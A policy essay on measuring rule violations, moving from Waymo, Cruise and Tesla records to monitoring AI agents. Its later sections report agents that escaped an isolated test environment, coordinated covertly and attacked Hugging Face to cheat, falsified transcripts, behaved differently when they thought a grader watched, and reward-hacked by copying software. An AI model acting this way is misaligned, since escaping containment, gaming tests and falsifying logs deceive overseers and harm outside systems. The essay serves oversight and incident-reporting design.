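| November 10 (probable) | A car tries to pass a highway-patrol traffic break on Interstate 280 |
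| November 11 | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways |
| November 17 | The order becomes public, and Waymo says it has paused freeway driving nationwide |
| November 19 | Waymo files a recall for closed freeway lanes and another for manual traffic control |

The June filing attributes the problem to two faults. Sometimes the software failed to recognize the construction zone. At other times it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, so a car might enter a closed lane to escape something in an open one. Better sensors would not have corrected this weighting. Waymo called it inappropriate, although a human driver might also enter a closed lane if a truck swerved toward them.

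Waymo had no finished remedy when it filed the recall in June and promised to update the filing. NHTSA published the amended version, dated July 2. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), freeway service resumed in late July, a month after the date in the filing. The dates may differ because the first cars to return carried no passengers.

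### Whether the fixes worked

The record shows three attempted corrections before the November recall, in April, June and early November, and cars entered closed lanes again after each one. The April changes are least to blame for the later incidents, because they dealt with closures that road agencies had planned and marked at the ramp, while the cars in May entered between cones from the next lane. The June software was meant to handle both situations, so the autumn incidents are much stronger evidence against it.

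It is harder to tell whether the June software reduced the problem. The filings list 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The counts are almost the same, but Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, and its fleet was larger by the autumn. Each period also runs only from the first listed incident to the last, which excludes any quiet weeks before or after. If no car entered a closed lane between late July and the end of September, the software may have helped considerably.

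The entries were not independent either. All 13 spring entries happened on three dates, and the seven cars on May 18 may have met the same closure. Because the cars share their software, seven entries at one closure give little more evidence about the flaw than one or two would. They are stronger evidence of the danger, though, because a road crew has to deal with every car that comes through.

Potter probably misdates two incidents that bear on the November 6 update, placing three Waymo cars' entry into the Burlingame closure on November 5 and the Interstate 280 incident on November 6. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that, according to the recall filing, three cars entered closed lanes on November 9. KQED, writing on November 17, put both incidents in the previous week, and Maxwell reports that ABC7 shared the Interstate 280 video on November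 10. If the Burlingame cars are the three in the filing, they entered the closure three days after the update, whereas on Potter's date they entered it the day before and would not be evidence against the update.

According to the filing, which Wilkins quotes, the November 6 update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". This suggests Waymo was trying to keep cars away from closures, for example by rerouting them, more than to teach them to recognize cones. Such a fix gives cars fewer chances to break the rule and can make road crews safer immediately, but a car that meets an unexpected closure may be just as likely to drive into it as before.

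Waymo's nationwide pause on freeway rides covers all five areas where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. No driverless Waymo car can enter a closed freeway lane during the pause, so the absence of such incidents will not be evidence of better driving.

### What it would take to reopen the freeways

The DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the freeway, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis*. The DMV has not published the standard the cars must meet. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The company can therefore collect some of that evidence during the pause.

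The rule of three gives a rough idea of how much testing Waymo needs. If the test cars meet 1,000 different closures and enter none of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, if the full fleet met 5,000 closures a month, up to 15 cars a month might drive into one. Waymo could add simulations, which are easy to repeat, but they only test the arrangements of cones and signs that its engineers thought to include.

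California could also calculate a compliance rate for this rule. The state's transportation department, Caltrans, publishes planned lane closures, and Waymo knows where its cars were. The DMV could match the two and count the closures the cars passed correctly as well as those they entered. This method would miss emergency closures, but those are fewer and the highway patrol keeps its own logs.

### Which records would have caught it

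Waymo said that the autumn incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and it mentioned none from the spring in its June filing. The 24 listed entries would therefore not appear in the federal crash data or in insurance claims, and even 240 such entries would not have changed Waymo's crash rate.

Other records probably include a few of these incidents. Wilkins mentions a San Francisco couple whose robotaxi accelerated through a freeway construction zone in May while police chased it. The Interstate 280 incident became known through a video that shows the car speeding past other traffic, coming close to a patrol car and signaling as if to pass. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it. Since July, highway patrol officers have also been able to write notices of AV noncompliance for such behavior, but it is not public whether they did so in these cases.

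Most of what outsiders know about the number of entries comes from Waymo's own filings, so the public count depends on what the company's monitoring detected and what its committees chose to list. To its credit, Waymo reviewed the Phoenix cases the day after the second group occurred, and the Bay Area cases the day after they happened.

### The recall over hand signals

Waymo filed another recall on November 19 because its cars could fail to stay stopped for a person directing traffic by hand. The recall followed an incident in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer and a collision resulted, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

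As in the school-bus recall, the car recognized the instruction and stopped, then moved again while the instruction still applied. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing truck assumes that the officer is still there and still wants them to wait. The software apparently did not retain the instruction long enough. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the person waving the car through a red light may not be an officer. If Waymo makes its cars more obedient to gestures, it also has to decide whose gestures they should obey.

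The recall may not cover everything that police have complained about. The collision that prompted it involved a car that failed to stay stopped, but Austin officers had also reported cars that would not move when waved on. Waymo says the update makes its cars respond better to manual commands in general, so it may help with both problems.

Each of the November recalls covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo had finished installing the hand-signal update on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The closed-lane recall still had no full remedy at the end of November, when Rivers described the freeway pause as the interim measure. Hogan's summary that a software update resolves the recall is therefore correct only for the hand-signal recall.

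Waymo had handled floodwater in a similar way earlier in the year. By April 20, it had tightened the weather limits on where its cars could drive and updated their maps while it developed a permanent remedy. NHTSA accepted these changes as an interim remedy but told the company to file an amended report describing the final one. Restricting the cars until a fix is ready seems sensible, but it means that one can tell little from a recall's date about whether the software has been corrected.

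### Cruise and the test of self-reporting

Recalls and crash reports both rely on the company to describe what its car did. The most serious known failure of this reliance began in San Francisco on the night of October 2, 2023. A human driver, who then fled, hit a woman crossing Fifth Street at Market Street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began pulling over to the curb. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour, and left her with severe injuries.

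Cruise's public statements concentrated on the first impact, which was not its fault. They described the other driver's collision and the robotaxi's hard braking but left out the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging when company representatives met regulators the day after the crash. The representatives planned to play the video without explaining it. They did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it in the video.

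The DMV said that the video it saw on October 3 ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the car's later movement only from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the full recording and received it on October 13. On October 24, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety.

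| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspension of driverless permits, October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500, 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, September 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine, after Cruise admitted submitting a false report, November 2024 |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for General Motors, which had put billions into Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a crash, and lost its chief executive within weeks. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

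The case can support arguments both for and against relying on self-reporting. The omission came out within two weeks, and the consequences were severe enough to frighten other companies. But this omission was hard to hide because a woman was badly hurt, firefighters had to free her from under the car, reporters were asking questions, and several agencies were sharing information. If Cruise had misdescribed an illegal turn that hurt nobody, officials would have had little reason to ask for the video.

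It also shows that a regulator needs both the power to demand data and a reason to think some is missing. The DMV got the recording once it knew there was more to see. California's 2026 rules on keeping and sharing crash data make checking companies' reports easier. An agency could go further by requesting the complete video for a random sample of reported crashes. Because a company could not predict which reports the agency would check, it would have to make all of them accurate.

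### Tesla's red lights and wrong-way driving

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that Tesla sells to car owners. The evaluation covered about 2.9 million vehicles and examined whether the system was breaking traffic law, in particular by running red lights and driving into lanes for oncoming traffic. The cars are not robotaxis, because a person has to supervise the system, but Tesla's robotaxis use related software.

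The case began with 58 incident reports; BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the same figure. NHTSA counted 14 crashes and 23 injuries among them in its opening summary. If each crash corresponds to one report, about three quarters of the reports concerned violations without a crash. By December 2025, NHTSA knew of about 80 incidents from 62 driver complaints, 14 Tesla reports and four media reports.

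Complaints could play such a large part because the person in the driver's seat saw the car run the light. That person usually owns the car, and NHTSA designed its complaint form mainly for owners. A robotaxi passenger may be looking at a phone, and an empty robotaxi has no witness inside.

The human driver also makes these complaints harder to interpret. Someone who runs a red light has a reason to blame the software, and only Tesla's data can confirm whether it was engaged. An attentive driver who brakes in time prevents the violation and may never report it, so the system's error rate is probably higher than its rate of completed violations. Dividing 80 incidents by 2.9 million cars would give a rate too low to be useful, because many owners seldom or never use the system and most who see a violation don't report it to the government.

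NHTSA found a pattern without needing a rate, because several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla told the agency that it had taken action to fix the problem there. Shared software would produce such a cluster if it misread one set of signals, and investigators can test for this at the intersection.

In January 2026, the case was still a preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA gave Tesla five more weeks, until February 23, to answer its questions. An open evaluation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect in the system. NHTSA had opened the case after judging that the reports looked alike, so Tesla's answers mattered most for showing how many similar events were in its own data.

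### Attention, candor and compliance

Recalls depend heavily on how closely a regulator is watching and how honest a company is, and may reflect these more than how well the company's cars obey the law. A pattern of violations becomes a recall only if someone notices it, someone judges that it creates a safety risk, and the company agrees or gives in. A company that never searched its logs for closed-lane entries would have had far less to recall than Waymo did.

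The timing of Waymo's recalls supports the objection too.

| Recall filed | Behavior | Vehicles | When new software reached the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | From November 2024 |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | By November 17, 2025 |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | June 16 to 29, 2026 |
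| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for hand signals | 4,488 | By November 6, 2026 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No full remedy by the end of November |

The recall in the first row, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers software released before November 7, 2024, so Waymo filed it six months after it began releasing the corrected version. Plotting Waymo's recalls by filing date would therefore place this defect in the wrong half-year. The number of vehicles per recall grew mostly because the fleet grew. Five recalls in 19 months, or six with the floodwater recall, might mean that the cars were getting worse, that Waymo was driving in more difficult places, or that NHTSA and the company were quicker to treat a driving error as a defect.

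Complaints give another reason to doubt that recalls track violations closely. Austin police had noticed problems with hand signals since July 2023, but the recall came more than three years later, after a collision.

The objection applies much less to the content of an individual recall. A company that files a recall admits to a defect in a document that plaintiffs and regulators can use against it, so it has little reason to invent one. Waymo's June filing is therefore very good evidence that its software could drive a car into a construction zone at speed, and that every car on the recalled software had the same weakness. No complaint or ticket establishes that much. The absence of a recall is much weaker evidence, especially for a company that has a small fleet or discloses little.

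Incidents after a remedy are also informative, even when the probability of detecting them is unknown. Eleven cars entered closed lanes after Waymo installed software meant to prevent it, so the remedy was incomplete regardless of how many other entries went unrecorded. Recalls can show that a flaw existed and sometimes that it survived a fix, but they are a poor basis for ranking companies because a company with more recalls may simply look harder for its own mistakes.

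NHTSA could make the filings more useful by requiring a company to report how often the relevant situation arose. Waymo's June filing would then have listed the closures its cars handled correctly alongside the 13 they entered. The same figure in November would have shown whether the June software had lowered the share of closures its cars entered.

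## What carries over to monitoring general-purpose AI agents

General-purpose AI agents carry out varied tasks by taking actions in software, such as running code or using websites. They break rules too, but outsiders have far fewer records of their violations than of robotaxis' violations. No agency publishes a monthly file of agents' mistakes, and bystanders rarely see agents at work. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and California officials concluded that the state's new reporting law did not cover the break-in.

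### What the laws require companies to report

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define these incidents the same way.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
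|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | In force |

The California deadlines come from the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the New York deadline, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the European clause.

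The definition of a critical safety incident matters more than the reporting deadlines. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. One of them involves a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. By contrast, a robotaxi crash enters the federal file if it causes $1,000 of damage.

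The fourth kind of incident requires no harm. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't know whether these conditions hold until someone has investigated, and the report is supposed to prompt that investigation.

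The public cannot get the reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and the versions that go to the governor and legislature may omit trade secrets. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish its own report on the incidents. New York's form will include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. NHTSA's crash form includes much more information.

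It is also unclear how many companies the California law covers. In January, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. In August, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, Mission Local reports.

European regulators have broader powers. They can demand technical records, question staff and examine models, and have opened confidential channels for employees and users to report violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). But Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. Article 73, a separate duty, covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has postponed the obligations for systems of that kind to December 2, 2027, according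 to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

### Databases and company disclosures

The best-known public incident databases are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Both draw on news articles, so they contain mostly incidents that journalists considered newsworthy. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the databases lack the activity logs, system details and information about tools needed to explain why an agent went wrong.

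Entries in these databases are also a poor unit for counting. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *EU Investigates X's Grok AI for Generating Harmful Sexual Content Involving Minors* (2026) describes European proceedings over sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok, then mentions action against TikTok, Meta and others over addictive design. This one entry therefore covers an unknown number of images and some unrelated complaints.

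Companies sometimes publish accounts of their own incidents. After OpenAI disclosed a case of its agents gaining unauthorized access to outside systems, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that theirs had done so too. These accounts can be very detailed, but none of the large developers seems to regularly publish how many violations its agents commit together with how many tasks they perform.

### The Hugging Face break-in

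Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into some of its servers. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own. They had been taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that OpenAI had meant to be isolated. They got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test.

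OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, shows that its staff had noticed related activity several times.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Similar activity continues in June |
| June 27 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
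| July 5 | An outage leads OpenAI staff to find that agents have taken control of a shared software service | OpenAI closes the routes it has found and resumes testing on July 7 |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face detects the break-in of July 11 to 13 | It removes the intruders, tells police and publishes an account |
| July 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises another alert | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in on July 20 and says so publicly on July 21 |

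The victim therefore found the break-in before the company responsible did. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe.

OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three spent six days at the company and read or analyzed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

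METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* was independent only in a limited sense. OpenAI chose the period, June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning signs in May. It also excluded its own investigation and planned remedies, and could redact any nonpublic information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. In a forum discussion of the report, a reader asked instead for "NTSB-level access", a reference to the National Transportation Safety Board, which decides for itself what to investigate and publish.

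California's emergency office told legislators on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The state attorney general later used a subpoena and, on November 16, sued OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

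### Publishing exposure along with counts

Those 80 incidents are hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran, just as robotaxi collision counts are hard to interpret without knowing how far the cars drove. AI companies should find it easier than carmakers to provide such totals, because their computers already record every task an agent starts.

The attack rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator, though. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, so the 700 attackers were somewhere between 1 and 4 percent of the total. They were 58 percent of the agents that used the message board in the period, and the "vast majority" of those active on the board during the attack. The last figure is the best measure of how agents respond when others invite them to join an attack, because most of the agents launched never received the invitation.

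Measures of exposure also have to separate testing from ordinary use. OpenAI turned off some safeguards for these tests. It later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT, its public product. Combining test incidents with customer incidents would be like combining crashes on a closed track with crashes on public streets.

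### Recording violations that harm nobody

This lesson may matter even more for agents than for cars. The notes that agents left for one another in May were the first sign of what became a coordinated attack, but they hurt no one, so a law that applies only after injury or great damage would not cover them.

Harmless violations are also worth recording because a violation that goes unnoticed during training can make later ones more likely. Developers train agents partly by rewarding successful results, so an agent that cheats without getting caught may earn the reward. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original instead. It received credit, and the training reinforced the copying.

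The objection is that agents take so many small actions that a duty to report each minor breach would overwhelm regulators and discourage companies from looking for breaches. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports, with some incidents anonymized and aggregated. A quarterly table of violations by type, with the number of tasks behind each, would take little effort and would have shown whether agents' attempts to leave their test environments were increasing before July.

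### Detection by someone other than the company

Outsiders have discovered some of the most important incidents involving AI agents. Hugging Face detected its own break-in, and outside researchers found a separate case in which OpenAI agents took over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The lesson from robotaxis holds for cases like these, in which an agent affected somebody else's system. But when an agent deletes a file on its user's computer or ignores an instruction inside a company's test environment, there is no equivalent of a parking officer or a bus camera to record it, and the only trace may be in a private log.

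Detecting violations from outside would therefore usually require giving an auditor access to logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete records for an initial period and extend it if an investigation requires it. In 2025, Anthropic kept records for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies, though some business customers could arrange for it to store nothing. A person's conversations with an agent are much more private than a car's position, so a blanket retention rule like California's, which requires robotaxi crash data to be kept for three years, would be hard to defend. But an auditor could examine a random sample of the conversations before the company deletes them.

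The auditor must also be able to trust the logs. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Nothing in the robotaxi records suggests that a car ever altered its log to hide what it did. Companies should keep a second record of agents' actions where the agents can't reach it.

### Number plates for agents

Police can identify a robotaxi's owner from a plate number that a passerby wrote down, but an AI agent can be harder to trace. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 events from the attack, but it wrote in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was behind them. The two companies made the connection only when they compared their findings and recognized some of the same stolen credentials.

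An identifier attached to an agent's requests would help with honest mistakes. If a shopping agent flooded a small store's website with orders, the owner could report the identifier to the company running the agent, which could look up the task. An identifier would have helped much less in July, because the OpenAI agents were using other people's credentials and were unlikely to present their own identifiers. Number plates work partly because a car without one is conspicuous, whereas a website cannot easily tell an agent without an identifier from an ordinary visitor.

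Developers could instead be required to search their records when a victim sends them the time and target of an attack. Hugging Face could then have asked the few companies with sufficiently capable models. This would not work against someone running a freely downloadable model on a private computer.

### Checking whether a fix worked

On July 5 and 6, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about. By July 8, agents had found another way to exchange messages and had reached the public internet again. As with Waymo's construction-zone software, the recurrence proved that the remedy was incomplete. It also showed that closing a route did not change what the agents tried to do.

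Testing a remedy should be much easier for agents than for cars. Waymo has to wait for its cars to meet more school buses, while a developer can give an agent the same task a thousand times overnight. *AIR* (2026), a study of automated incident response for agents, tests whether the rule its system writes after each incident prevents the same incident in later runs, and reports good results for coding agents. But preventing an exact repeat is a low standard, so a developer also needs to test the remedy on new tasks likely to provoke similar behavior.

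Rerunning an incident requires the right model and settings. Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to give the exact version of the system involved, which robotaxi companies often withhold from the public. After the break-in, OpenAI restricted access to the research model that had done most of the damage. That was a sensible safety measure, but it prevented outsiders, including METR, from running experiments to test explanations for the model's behavior.

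### Logging what people told the agent

When a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals, the recorded question and answer let investigators see how the violation happened. Monitoring AI agents requires the same kind of record of human input, because users constantly approve actions, widen permissions and answer questions. The agent's own log may not capture all of this input. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose log may not show whether the user or the agent had agreed to a data policy in an earlier session.

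The record should also include staff decisions. A log of the agents' actions alone would not show that someone at OpenAI looked at the alert on June 27 and let the test continue.

Agents also take instructions from one another, which has no close parallel among robotaxis. METR used AI models to help read the transcripts, and one model suggested that an agent's malicious act was less worrying because the other agents on the board had approved it. A useful log therefore has to record who gave each approval and whether they had the authority to do so.

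### Penalties for incomplete reports

Regulators could punish Cruise for leaving the dragging of a pedestrian out of its crash reports because the company had a legal duty to report the crash fully. No such duty exists yet for most agent incidents. California's case against OpenAI instead relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and seeks $2,500 for each proven violation of the unfair practices law. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 is an allegation, and may partly reflect different definitions of losing control.

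Penalties can backfire when disclosure is voluntary. A company that publishes a partial account risks a lawsuit over what it left out, and it would give its critics less to use against it by publishing nothing. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies offering information voluntarily already face more scrutiny than those that don't. A clear duty to report should therefore come before fines for incomplete reports. OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

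### Where agents differ from cars

A police officer can look up nearly every rule that a robotaxi has to follow while driving. An AI agent's rules are spread across computer-crime and privacy laws, its developer's policies, the terms of the websites it visits, and its user's requests. These can conflict. Ezell and colleagues mention a car dealership's sales agent that a customer asks to research something unrelated. Whether helping is a violation depends on whose instructions take priority. In the July tests, OpenAI had told the agents to hack one target, so the violation was hacking others.

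Driving also has a natural unit, the mile, and a natural comparison, the human driver. Nobody has found an equivalent of the mile for agents. An hour of work, a task or a dollar of computing can involve one action or thousands. Employers also don't keep good records of how often office workers open files they shouldn't, so it usually isn't yet possible to tell whether an agent is more law-abiding than a person. Comparing an agent with its previous version is more practical, but it can't show whether either is good enough.

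Versions change quickly, and the model is only one of the parts that change. Waymo needed almost two weeks to install its school-bus update on every car, whereas an AI company can change an agent's standing instructions for all users at once. Ezell and colleagues recount that such a change in May 2025 led Grok to bring up a political topic in unrelated conversations. A violation rate measured in the spring may therefore be out of date by summer, even if the product's name is the same.

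Some models can also tell when they are being tested, whereas a robotaxi probably drives the same way with or without police nearby. The agents in the July tests wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts, and they worked hard on what it would see. Their behavior clearly depended on who they thought was checking. An agent that is more careful when it recognizes a test will comply more often in testing than in use. Auditing random samples of ordinary work reduces this problem, because nothing about the task marks it as a test.

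### A worked example

Suppose a company lets a coding agent fix bugs but forbids it to change files outside the project it is working on. This rule is narrow enough that compliance can be measured, provided someone defines its terms first.

| Element | Definition |
|---|---|
| Rule | The agent may not create, change or delete a file outside the project folder unless the user has approved that change |
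| Opportunity | A task during which the agent was technically able to change outside files |
| Violation | A task with at least one unapproved outside change |
| Detector | A record of file changes kept by the operating system, stored where the agent cannot alter it |
| Violation rate | Tasks with a violation divided by all opportunities |

The company still has to decide in advance whether the temporary files that many programming tools routinely write elsewhere on the computer count as outside changes. It also has to check the file record against the user's approvals. If the user clicked a button that approved everything, an outside change did not break this rule, though it may have been unwise.

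In one month, the agent completes 50,000 tasks that count as opportunities, and the detector finds violations in 150, a rate of 0.3 percent. If the company had instead counted each file change as an opportunity, at 40 changes per task, the rate for the same conduct would have been below 0.01 percent. Both figures would be correct, but the second would mostly reflect how many files the agent edits.

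The average hides where the problem is. Reviewers sort the tasks by whether the agent could have finished them without leaving the project folder:

| Kind of task | Opportunities | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible within the folder | 48,000 | 30 | 0.06% |
| Impossible within the folder | 2,000 | 120 | 6% |
| All | 50,000 | 150 | 0.3% |

The agent rarely breaks the rule when it can finish a task without doing so, but it breaks the rule in one of every 17 tasks that it cannot otherwise finish. Impossible tasks also played a large part in the July incident. METR found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. If the number of impossible tasks doubled the next month and the total number of tasks stayed the same, the overall violation rate would rise to about 0.54 percent with no change in how the agent behaves.

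The company can estimate the detection probability directly, which is almost impossible for robotaxis. It makes 100 unapproved changes in varied ways and counts how many the detector finds. If the detector finds 80, the 150 recorded violations imply about 188 real ones, with a range of roughly 170 to 210 from the uncertainty in that test alone. Changes unlike any of the 100 could still go undetected.

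The company could also get a human baseline here by giving some of the impossible tasks to its programmers and comparing the rates, because the operating system records changes in the same way whoever makes them.

After an update, the company would want to rerun the impossible tasks. By the rule of three, 50 tasks without a violation would make the old rate of 6 percent implausible, and about 500 without a violation would show that the rate had fallen below 0.6 percent. The tasks should come from many different projects.

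### The case against the comparison

Even if this arithmetic is right, robotaxis may be the wrong model for monitoring AI agents. Traffic violations are frequent, mostly unintended and limited in the damage they can do, so a city can reasonably count them for a year before it acts. The agent incidents that worry people most are rare, may involve deliberate evasion, and could do far more harm than a car. A low violation rate is weak evidence about the risk of such incidents. If 700 agents join one attack, a database may record one incident or 700 violations, and neither number measures how serious the attack was.

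A skeptic could object that cars do not look for gaps in the system that monitors them, while AI agents might. Publishing exactly which violations a detector catches helps the public judge a company, but agents that read or train on that information could learn what the detector misses. A good compliance rate on minor rules might also make people less careful about major ones, as Waymo's excellent crash record could have distracted people from its cars' behavior in construction zones.

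Aviation may be a better guide for rare, serious cases. Its investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes, from an individual's error to the organization's practices, and Ezell and colleagues adapt that approach to AI agents. Gathering reports doesn't reduce risk by itself, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out, and analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage.

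The skeptic is largely right about catastrophic risk, and companies should not treat a compliance rate as evidence that a powerful agent is safe to release. The objection is much weaker for everyday use, where violations are common enough to count and most are probably mistakes. The two kinds of case are connected, since the July attack grew out of smaller violations that OpenAI's monitoring had partly caught. But a better count would not have been enough on June 27, because OpenAI's staff had already traced the alert to the right test and had no rule requiring them to stop the test after such a finding.
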